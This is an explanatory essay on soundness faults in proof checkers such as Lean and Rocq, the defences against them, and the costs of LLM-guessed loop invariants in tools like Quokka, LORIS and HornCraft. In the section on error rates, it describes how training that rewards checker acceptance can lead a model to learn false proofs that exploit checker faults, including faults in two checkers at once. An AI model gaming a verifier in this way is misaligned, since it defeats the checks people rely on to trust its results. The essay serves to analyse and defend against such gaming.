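The release notes for Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August, list three further soundness faults (Lean, 2026). One of them affected people who used comparator without a second checker. Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more (Lean, 2026). Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found and reported all three using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel, and the third was in the runtime, which also had the memory fault exposed by lean-zip's tests. The runtime fault that Selsam reported could be exploited only on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. In total, Lean fixed eight soundness faults in under two months.

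*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reported that nobody had found a soundness fault in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous generation, in any release. For Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, the developers' list *critical-bugs.md* contains 49 fixed faults and 6 open ones for versions 8.0 (2004) to 8.20 (2024), an average of between two and three a year. One fault entered the code in May 2006 and was still there in January 2014. The list also covers faults outside the kernel, including library axioms that contradict each other and a command that fails to report some of a proof's assumptions.

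In his post on the Collatz case, Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs and that someone may discover a monstrous one tomorrow. This is not enough information to calculate a rate of soundness bugs to compare with Rocq's.

These figures include only the faults that people found, so they depend on how hard people looked. The discovery of eight faults in under two months shows that a low historical count is weak evidence about what a determined search with newer models would find, but it does not show that Lean's kernel was much worse than Rocq's.

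### From zero to nearly certain

A sound checker never accepts a false claim, whatever the proposer and however many attempts it makes. A nearly sound checker has a small chance of error that accumulates over attempts, so its guarantee weakens as the attempts increase.

Let e be the fraction of a proposer's false candidates that the checker wrongly accepts. The checker rejects a given false candidate with probability 1 − e. If the attempts are independent, it rejects all n false candidates with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, so it accepts at least one with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

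| Attempts | Sound checker, e = 0 | Faulty checker, e = one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0 | 99.995% |

The attempts can be spread across different claims. A system that makes a thousand attempts at each of a thousand false claims has the same 63% chance of getting at least one accepted.

### The error rate depends on the proposer

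The value of e depends on both the checker and the candidates the proposer offers.

The claim that x never equals 703 is false, so a sound checker rejects all 54 candidates of the form "x mod m = r" with m from 2 to 10. A faulty checker that skips the step condition whenever a candidate involves remainders after division by 9 would accept "x mod 9 = 3", because 3 satisfies it and 703, which leaves remainder 1, does not. It would still reject the other 53. The table shows how four proposers would do against this faulty checker.

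| Proposer | Chance of a false acceptance within 54 attempts |
|---|---|
| offers only remainders after division by 7 | 0 |
| picks one of the 54 candidates at random each time | 64% |
| tries each of the 54 candidates once | 100% |
| has learned that "x mod 9 = 3" passes | 100%, on the first attempt |

For the random proposer, e is 1/54, and the formula gives 64%. The third proposer does better than the formula predicts because its attempts are not independent: it never repeats a failure. For the last one, e is 1. (Submitting the same candidate over and over achieves nothing if the checker always gives the same answer.)

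Training can turn the second kind of proposer into the fourth without anyone intending it. If training rewards a model whenever the checker accepts, it favours whatever passes, and a false claim can pass only through a fault in the checker. The central claim of the first section did not depend on the proposer's accuracy or goals, but both matter once the checker has a fault.

Lean's documentation makes a similar distinction. According to the September release notes, the three faults fixed in that version require deliberately constructed input, so they matter for proofs from untrusted sources and not for people who check only their own work. For those people, e may be practically zero. Lean's manual also defines "malicious" proofs as those built to mislead the user or exploit bugs, and it includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category.

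### When two failure rates can be multiplied

A natural defence is to require a second checker to accept the proof too. If each checker accepts one false candidate in a million, multiplying the rates gives one in a trillion, and a million attempts would have only a one-in-a-million chance of success.

The chance that both checkers accept a false candidate equals the first checker's e times the chance that the second accepts it *given that the first did*. We can replace that second factor with the second checker's own e only if an error by the first makes an error by the second no more likely. This condition can fail in several ways.

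The checkers may share code or a design. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, is written in Lean, but Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* says that it derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its faults. lean4lean did share the fault behind the Collatz disproof, because its code for the relevant data types was ported from the official kernel. For a proof that exploits only that fault, the second factor is 1, so running lean4lean as a second checker adds no protection.

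Separately written checkers can also have the same fault. Nanoda, an independent program, accepted the false proof that exploited one of the September faults. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean did not have that fault, so a checker that shares code with the kernel can still reject a false proof that a more independent one accepts.

The proposer may also look for candidates that get past both checkers. Suppose a second faulty checker skips the step condition whenever a candidate mentions remainders after division by 6. Among the 54 candidates, it wrongly accepts only "x mod 6 = 3". No candidate passes both checkers, so the pair is sound for this set of candidates, although multiplying their error rates would give 1 in 2,916. But if the proposer may join formulas with "and", it can offer "x mod 9 = 3 and x mod 6 = 3". Both checkers then skip the step condition and accept the false claim.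 The Collatz disproof similarly combined two unrelated faults in one proof.

Multiplying the two checkers' error rates is therefore reasonable when the checkers were built independently and the proposer's errors are unrelated to the faults in either, as with ordinary slips in an honest proof. But a proposer that searches for candidates the checkers will accept may eventually find a false one that passes both, if one exists, however small the product of the two rates. If no such candidate exists, the pair is sound even though neither checker is sound alone.

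A second checker still makes the search harder, because the proposer needs a single proof that exploits a fault in each. The developers concluded from the Collatz case that independent checking still works but that users need current versions of both programs. Users also have to turn on the second checker, nanoda, which is listed as optional on Lean's comparator page and is off in the sample configuration.

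According to Lean, a disagreement between checkers can also expose bugs that neither would reveal alone. The Lean Kernel Arena runs many checkers on the same proofs, including one written in the typesetting language TeX. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* shows that version 4.35.0 of the official kernel rejects all 150 proofs that a checker should reject. Nanoda gives the expected answer on 148 of them and lean4lean on 143. These scores don't measure e, since developers can see the tests and fix whatever fails, while a searching proposer looks for cases that the tests miss.

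### Checking again in a clean process

Lean's manual recommends stronger checks for less trusted sources. For everyday work, it is enough that the editor shows the theorem as proved. Listing the axioms the proof uses is a stronger check, which reveals gaps and added assumptions. lean4checker goes further by reading the finished proofs from disk and running them through the kernel again. This catches proofs that a plug-in added without the kernel checking them and errors in how Lean tracked what it had checked.

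Comparator offers the strongest protection. The user writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code should do no damage. It then exports the proof, checks it outside the sandbox, and confirms that the proved theorem matches the trusted statement, which also prevents the proposer from replacing the specification.

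Fresh re-checking protected against the first July fault because that attack had to run alongside the kernel, but it could not protect against the second because the exported proof still contained what the kernel failed to check. Running the same kernel on the same proof again gives the same wrong answer, so fresh re-checking reduces e only for errors that come from the original process. Even with nanoda switched on, the user has to trust the sandbox, comparator's own code and the statement in the trusted file.

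### Smaller kernels

A smaller kernel has fewer places for faults, and Rocq's list supports keeping optimizations out. Of the 49 fixed faults, 19 were in the parts that evaluate expressions and decide whether two of them are equal, where Rocq uses compiled code for speed. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, omits those fast evaluators, so two of the six open faults cannot affect it. Coqchk also rejects the files produced by two others. Of the remaining two, one affects both programs and the other affects only coqchk. One of the September faults in Lean also came from an optimization, which stored the results of earlier comparisons.

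A small kernel still depends on other software. Lean now requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in earlier versions could cause unsound results in Lean in rare cases.

Proving the kernel correct would be a stronger safeguard than keeping it small. Carneiro proved parts of lean4lean correct, and it can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 20% to 50% more time than the official kernel takes. But the proofs did not cover the whole program, and lean4lean still had the July fault.

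### Narrower candidates

Another defence is to limit what the proposer can submit. An arbitrary proof term can define new data types and use every feature of the kernel, and a Lean submission may also contain programs that run while Lean builds the proof. Triggering either July fault required such a program. Lean's front end translates what people write into terms for the kernel. It would have caught the ill-formed expression in the Collatz disproof, but the program passed its definition directly to the kernel.

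An invariant proposer needs far less freedom. A model can supply just the formula "x mod 7 = 3", and a trusted tool can build the three conditions and their proofs. The model then cannot define a data type or run a program, so it cannot trigger either July fault.

A checker can still be unsound when the language is narrow, because the fault may lie in a part that the language still uses. The checker that mishandles remainders after division by 9 fails on a very simple formula, and a candidate with enormous numbers might trigger a bug in the arithmetic library. A tool can reduce this risk further by limiting the size of the numbers and the length of the formula. If only 54 candidates are possible, a person could work out the right verdict on each by hand and compare it with the checker's, which nobody could do for every possible proof term.

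## What wrong and weak guesses cost on 866 C programs

Even with a sound checker, each bad guess takes time to produce and check, and if no good guess turns up, a true claim stays unproved. Wei and colleagues measured both effects for Quokka, in which a verifier checks whether a model's guess is true and whether it helps prove the target.

### Nine models and one verifier

The test set contains 866 C programs with loops, drawn from SV-COMP. They average 52 lines, and some have several loops, several functions, arrays or pointers. Each of nine language models made one guess per program. Wei and colleagues then compared Ultimate Automizer's results with and without the guess, under time limits of 60 and 500 seconds that included the model's running time.

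In the table, a guess counts as verified if Ultimate Automizer proved it within 1.2 times the time it needed for the original program. An extra program is one that Ultimate Automizer solved with the guess but not without it under the same limit.

| Model | Verified guesses | Solved in 60 s | Extra programs, 60 s | Extra programs, 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 342 | 321 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 419 | 402 | 5 | 0 |
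| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 466 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 500 | 474 | 11 | 0 |
| o3 | 550 | 534 | 17 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 591 | 16 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 659 | 17 | 1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 661 | 15 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 681 | 21 | 1 |

The best model produced more than twice as many verified guesses as the weakest, but the number of extra programs stayed small and was never more than one with 500 seconds. Wei and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to find useful invariants for the hardest programs.

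The choice of programs is probably part of the reason. The study was mainly meant to measure speed, so it concentrates on programs that Ultimate Automizer can solve alone within the time budget, which leaves few additional programs that guesses could help solve at 500 seconds. Guesses can help with harder programs too. Of the 47 harder programs from the Lemur experiments, none of which Ultimate Automizer solves in ten minutes, Quokka with GPT-5.2 solved 24, in 29 seconds on average.

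The same selection makes the failures look worse. With GPT-5.2's guesses, Quokka solved 710 programs in 500 seconds and left 156 unsolved. Ultimate Automizer could probably have solved most of those 156 without the guesses.

### More guesses and more time

One remedy is to ask for several guesses and keep whichever leads to the fastest proof. If each guess has an independent 30% chance of being useful, four guesses include a useful one 76% of the time, eight 94% and sixteen 99.7%. Going from eight guesses to sixteen doubles the work but raises the chance of a useful guess by less than six percentage points. More guesses don't help on a program where the model never produces a useful one.

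Quokka's results with GPT-5.2 improved up to eight guesses and then levelled off. Wei and colleagues attribute this to competition for processors and memory. Each guess needs two verifier queries and the tool runs them all at once, so eight guesses mean sixteen verifiers running on one machine.

Competition for processors may have slowed verification even with only eight guesses. Going from one guess to eight raised the number of extra programs solved from 21 to 25 under the 60-second limit and from 1 to 3 under the 500-second limit. But the average time also rose, from 22 to 27 seconds under the shorter limit and from 105 to 144 under the longer one. With enough processors, taking the fastest of eight guesses should seldom be slower than relying on one. The additional queries probably slowed down programs that a single guess would have solved quickly.

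Longer time limits also stopped helping much after 1,200 seconds. With one guess from GPT-5.2, Quokka solved 710 programs with a limit of 500 seconds, 761 with 1,200 and 763 with 1,800.

Adding two examples to the prompt raised the total at 500 seconds from 710 to 763, which was the same effect as using the longest time limit. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered the total to 638. For many of these programs, a better guess helped more than extra time to check a poor one.

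### Fifty guesses that ran out of time

Wei and colleagues examined 50 randomly chosen timeouts by hand to find out what was wrong with the unhelpful guesses. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in the running loop.

| Finding | Cases | Equivalent in the running loop |
|---|---|---|
| The guess repeats the target | 19 | "x ≠ 700" |
| The guess almost repeats the target | 4 | "x < 700 or x > 700" |
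| The guess is trivial | 9 | "x > 0" |
| The guess is false | 7 | "x ≤ 100" |
| The target itself is false | 6 | the target "x ≠ 703" |
| The guess is strong but too hard to check | 5 | none, as "x mod 7 = 3" is easy to check |

In 32 of the 50 cases, the guess was too weak to help because it either restated the problem or contained too little information. Only seven guesses were false.

A weak guess can waste more time than a false one because the verifier can't refute a true statement. It can discard the false guess "x ≤ 100" as soon as it finds a run in which x reaches 101. With "x ≠ 700", which is true but weak, it has to keep trying until it proves the original claim or reaches the time limit.

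The sample leaves out guesses that the verifier refuted in time, so it understates how often models guess wrong. A separate breakdown lists 546 failures for GPT-5.2: 56 refuted guesses and 490 timeouts. If 14% of those timeouts also involved false guesses, as in the sample of 50, false guesses would account for about 23% of the failures, or about 35% if the rate were twice as high. These proportions are rough because the paper gives no time limit for the breakdown, and 546 is far more than the 156 programs that GPT-5.2 left unsolved at 500 seconds. Still, both sets of figures suggest that weak guesses caused more failures here than false ones.

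A verifier can time out even on a guess that is easy to prove. In one of the timeouts, two variables, c and y, start at 0 and rise by 1 in every iteration, and the model guessed c = y. A person can prove this in one line, but Ultimate Automizer did not finish. The loop also adds the fifth power of y to another variable, which may have slowed the verifier down. The loop runs at most five times, so running it for each of the six permitted inputs would have shown whether the target holds, without any invariant.

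In another case, x adds up the numbers from 1 to y and the target is y² − 2x + y = 0. The model guessed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is useless to Quokka because it is the same equation rearranged. A checker that only tested the three conditions for an inductive invariant might have accepted it, because each loop iteration preserves the equation. So whether a guess is useful depends partly on how the verifier uses it.

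### The cost in time

Producing a guess takes time, as does checking it. In Quokka, the models took between 0.3 seconds (Llama 3.1 8B) and 8.1 seconds (o3) per guess, usually a small part of the total. But this difference in speed can matter when the time limit is short. With 60 seconds per program, o3 solved 60 more programs than Qwen2.5 72B, though its average time was two seconds longer.

Other tools spend most of their running time waiting for and communicating with the model. In HornCraft, a 2026 tool that queries a model repeatedly, this took 86% of the running time in the median run on one group of problems and 88% on another.

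The tool that needs the fewest guesses is not always the fastest. Bharti and colleagues report invariants for all 133 small programs in a standard collection, with one or two guesses per program on average. OpenAI's o1 got each one right at the first attempt but took 55 seconds per program, while the smaller o1-mini averaged 1.04 guesses and 14.5 seconds. (These totals are reliable only if the tool sent the solver three separate queries, unlike the listing printed in the paper.)

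The largest delay often comes from a formula that the solver cannot finish. If the model needs one second per guess, ten guesses take 30 seconds in total when the solver refutes each in two seconds, but 610 seconds when each runs into a 60-second limit. A shorter limit reduces this delay but also discards good guesses that take longer to check.

### The cost in coverage

A tool loses coverage when it leaves true claims unproved. This can happen even when the model's guess is true, because the guess may still fail the step condition.

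Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) describe such a case from their tool LORIS in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*. The program has a switch that never changes. If it is on, k stays 0, and if it is off, j always equals 2k + 2. The model guessed "j = 2k + 2 or k = 0", which is true in every round.

A loop with this pattern shows why the guess fails. Let j start at 2 and k at 0, and let each round add 4 to j if the switch is on, and otherwise add 2 to j and 1 to k. The guess allows a state that the program never reaches, with the switch on, j = 4 and k = 1. From that state, the next round takes j to 8 and leaves k at 1, so neither half of the guess holds. The invariant has to mention the switch: k = 0 if it is on, and j = 2k + 2 if it is off.

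After the rejection, the model weakened its guess instead of adding the switch. It proposed that j − 2k − 2 is a multiple of 4, which passes the step condition but is not enough to prove the target. In other attempts it deleted the guess.

An experiment with older models suggests that the step condition causes particular trouble. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin, 2025) asked GPT-4o for a separate formula for each of the three conditions. It succeeded 45% of the time for the start, 40% for the exit and only 15% for the step. Each condition has a trivial solution, since the formula "true" always passes the start and step conditions, and "false" always passes the step and exit conditions. GPT-4o evidently tried to produce more substantial formulas about the program, and these usually failed the step condition. When models were shown why a guess had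 failed, they repaired at most 16% of the failures, though newer systems have done better.

The solver can also reduce coverage by timing out on a good guess or, over the real numbers, by reporting a false alarm, as dReal can in FOSSIL.

### The cost in completeness

More time and better models can reduce those losses, but some true claims will always remain unproved. This is because no computer program can decide, for every program, whether it stops, as Alan Turing proved in 1936.

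For any program M that needs no input, we can write a loop that runs one step of M per iteration and sets a variable "stopped" to 1 if M ends. The specification that "stopped" is never 1 holds exactly when M runs forever.

Suppose that some language of formulas contained a suitable invariant for every true claim of this kind, and that a solver could always finish checking a formula in that language. We could then test all the formulas one after another while also running M. Either we would see M stop, or we would eventually find an invariant proving that it runs forever. We could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

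Every such language therefore lacks an invariant for some true claims. The argument applies even to loops that only add 1 to integer counters, subtract 1 and test for zero, with invariants built from addition and comparison, because such loops can imitate any computer and a solver can always check such invariants. A richer language would contain more invariants, but either it would still miss some or the solver could no longer check every formula.

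Real machines have finite memory, so in principle an algorithm could examine every state. But two 64-bit variables alone have 2¹²⁸ combinations of values, far too many to examine.

A poor proposer can make more proofs fail by missing invariants that the language can express. Suppose a proposer for the example loop offers only upper and lower bounds on x. No upper bound holds, because x grows forever, and any lower bound that admits 3 also admits 700. The proposer could guess forever without finding an invariant that proves x never equals 700, although "x mod 7 = 3" would prove it.

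### Running the ordinary verifier alongside

A tool can limit the harm from a bad guess by running the ordinary verifier without the guess at the same time. Pinto and colleagues evaluate their guesses this way, running the two checks on the guess alongside the original query and using the original query's answer if the checks settle nothing.

Suppose the verifier needs T seconds alone and G seconds using the guess, where G may be infinite. If one processor divides its time equally between the two runs, the faster run finishes after at most twice the time it needs, so the total never exceeds 2T, however bad the guess is. For example, if the verifier needs 40 seconds alone, the answer arrives after 80 seconds with a useless guess and after 10 seconds with a good guess that cuts the work to 5.

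The factor of two depends on reserving half the processor's time for the ordinary verifier. Quokka makes two queries per guess, so a single guess means three runs, including the ordinary verifier's, and dividing the time equally among them could triple the wait. Eight guesses would mean seventeen runs, and the wait could be seventeen times as long. Running them on separate processors need not add any delay, but the total computing still grows.

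The bound covers only processor time. If several verifiers need more memory than the machine has, all of them may slow down or crash. A fixed time limit also has to double. In the example, the verifier would finish within a 60-second limit on its own but miss it if it shared the processor with work on a useless guess.

With these precautions, the guesses can only add to what the verifier proves. For GPT-5.2, running both routes on separate processors would solve every program that Ultimate Automizer solves alone, plus the 21 extra programs at 60 seconds or the one extra program at 500 seconds.

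### Alternating guesses with a systematic list

The ordinary verifier may itself miss invariants. To be sure of finding any invariant that a chosen language can express, a tool can list all the formulas in that language, for example by length, and alternate between trying the model's guesses and trying the next formula on the list.

If every check ends and a suitable invariant is nth on the list, the tool finds it within 2n checks, even if the model contributes nothing. In the running example, the list might contain the formulas "x mod m = r", ordered by m and then r, starting with m = 2. The formula "x mod 7 = 3" is 24th, so the tool finds it by the 48th check, though a good model might supply it for the first.

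The tool gets stuck if a check never ends. A fixed limit of 60 seconds per check would avoid this but would miss any invariant that takes longer to check. It is better to work in rounds, where in round k the tool spends up to k seconds on each of the first k formulas. If the 24th formula is an invariant that takes a few seconds to check, the tool finds it by the end of round 24, after at most 4,900 seconds, even if other checks on the list would run forever.

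The guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about ten trillion strings of length ten, and testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 300 years. The list ensures that a bad proposer cannot permanently prevent the search from reaching an invariant, but a practical search still depends on good guesses.

If the claim is false, the list goes on forever, because no invariant exists. So the tool must also search for a violation, for example by trying all runs of one step, then all runs of two steps, and so on.

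### Reducing the waste

Some recent systems try to make the guesses more useful. When a guess fails in LORIS, the tool asks the model for a step-by-step argument that the failed condition should hold. The model then translates each step into a logical implication, and a solver looks for steps that do not follow.

In the paper's example, j counts the rounds of a loop from 1 to m, and a goes up or down by 1 in each round. The target is that a ends between −m and m. The model proposed a correct invariant, that a stays between −(j − 1) and j − 1, but omitted the bound that j is at most m + 1. When the feedback was only that its invariants were insufficient, the model replaced the useful one with the target, the most common mistake among Quokka's timeouts. Its written argument went directly from j > m to j = m + 1, which requires the missing bound, and the solver rejected that step. After LORIS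 reported the rejected step, the model added the bound, and the proof succeeded.

Li and colleagues compared LORIS with two earlier tools on 460 single-loop C programs. With GPT-4.1 and five runs per program, LORIS solved 445 programs at least once and succeeded in 93.1% of runs. Clause2Inv, which assembles invariants from fragments the model supplies, solved 409 and succeeded in 84.9%. LaM4Inv, which feeds counterexamples back to the model, solved 414 and succeeded in 84.6%.

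LORIS gained coverage but took 56 seconds on average for a successful run, compared with 12 for Clause2Inv, and used more than three times as much input text. A manual check also found 18 errors in 108 steps of the translation into logic. Such errors can mislead the model, but Frama-C still checks the final invariant.

HornCraft reduces another kind of waste, searching for a proof when the target is false. The target was false in six of Quokka's 50 timeouts. Jiang (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Bi-Approximate CHC Solving*, lets the model propose invariants to prove a claim and shortcuts to refute it. A shortcut describes the effect of many steps at once, and a solver must confirm that a real sequence of steps can produce every change it allows.

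To disprove the false claim that x never equals 703 in the running loop, the tool can use the shortcut that 100 rounds can take x to x + 700. It can build this shortcut from smaller ones. Each round adds 7, so two rounds add 14. Joining two of those jumps gives four rounds, which add 28, and further doubling leads to 64 rounds, which add 448. Joining the shortcuts for 64, 32 and 4 rounds gives 100 rounds and an increase of 700. The solver needs only seven small checks, and it would reject a wrong shortcut such as "two rounds add 15" at the first check.

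Jiang tested HornCraft with GPT-5.6 Sol on 260 problems that Spacer, a solver that uses no language model, had failed to settle in 30 minutes. HornCraft settled 228 of them, compared with 202 when it could not use shortcuts. Most of the difference came from refutations, which rose from 22 to 42. Proofs rose from 180 to 186, which could be chance because each version ran only once. On the problems with branching derivations, HornCraft found four refutations with shortcuts and five without.

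Training can also reduce wasted guesses. Pinto and colleagues train small models only on invariants that make the verifier faster, which excludes those that are true but useless. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, damage correct invariants, for instance by dropping a clause or changing "<" to "≤", and train a model to repair them from the verifier's error messages. Training on these repairs and on examples where the model had to supply a missing invariant raised a small model's first-attempt verification rate on 472 Dafny programs from 8.1% to 50.8%.
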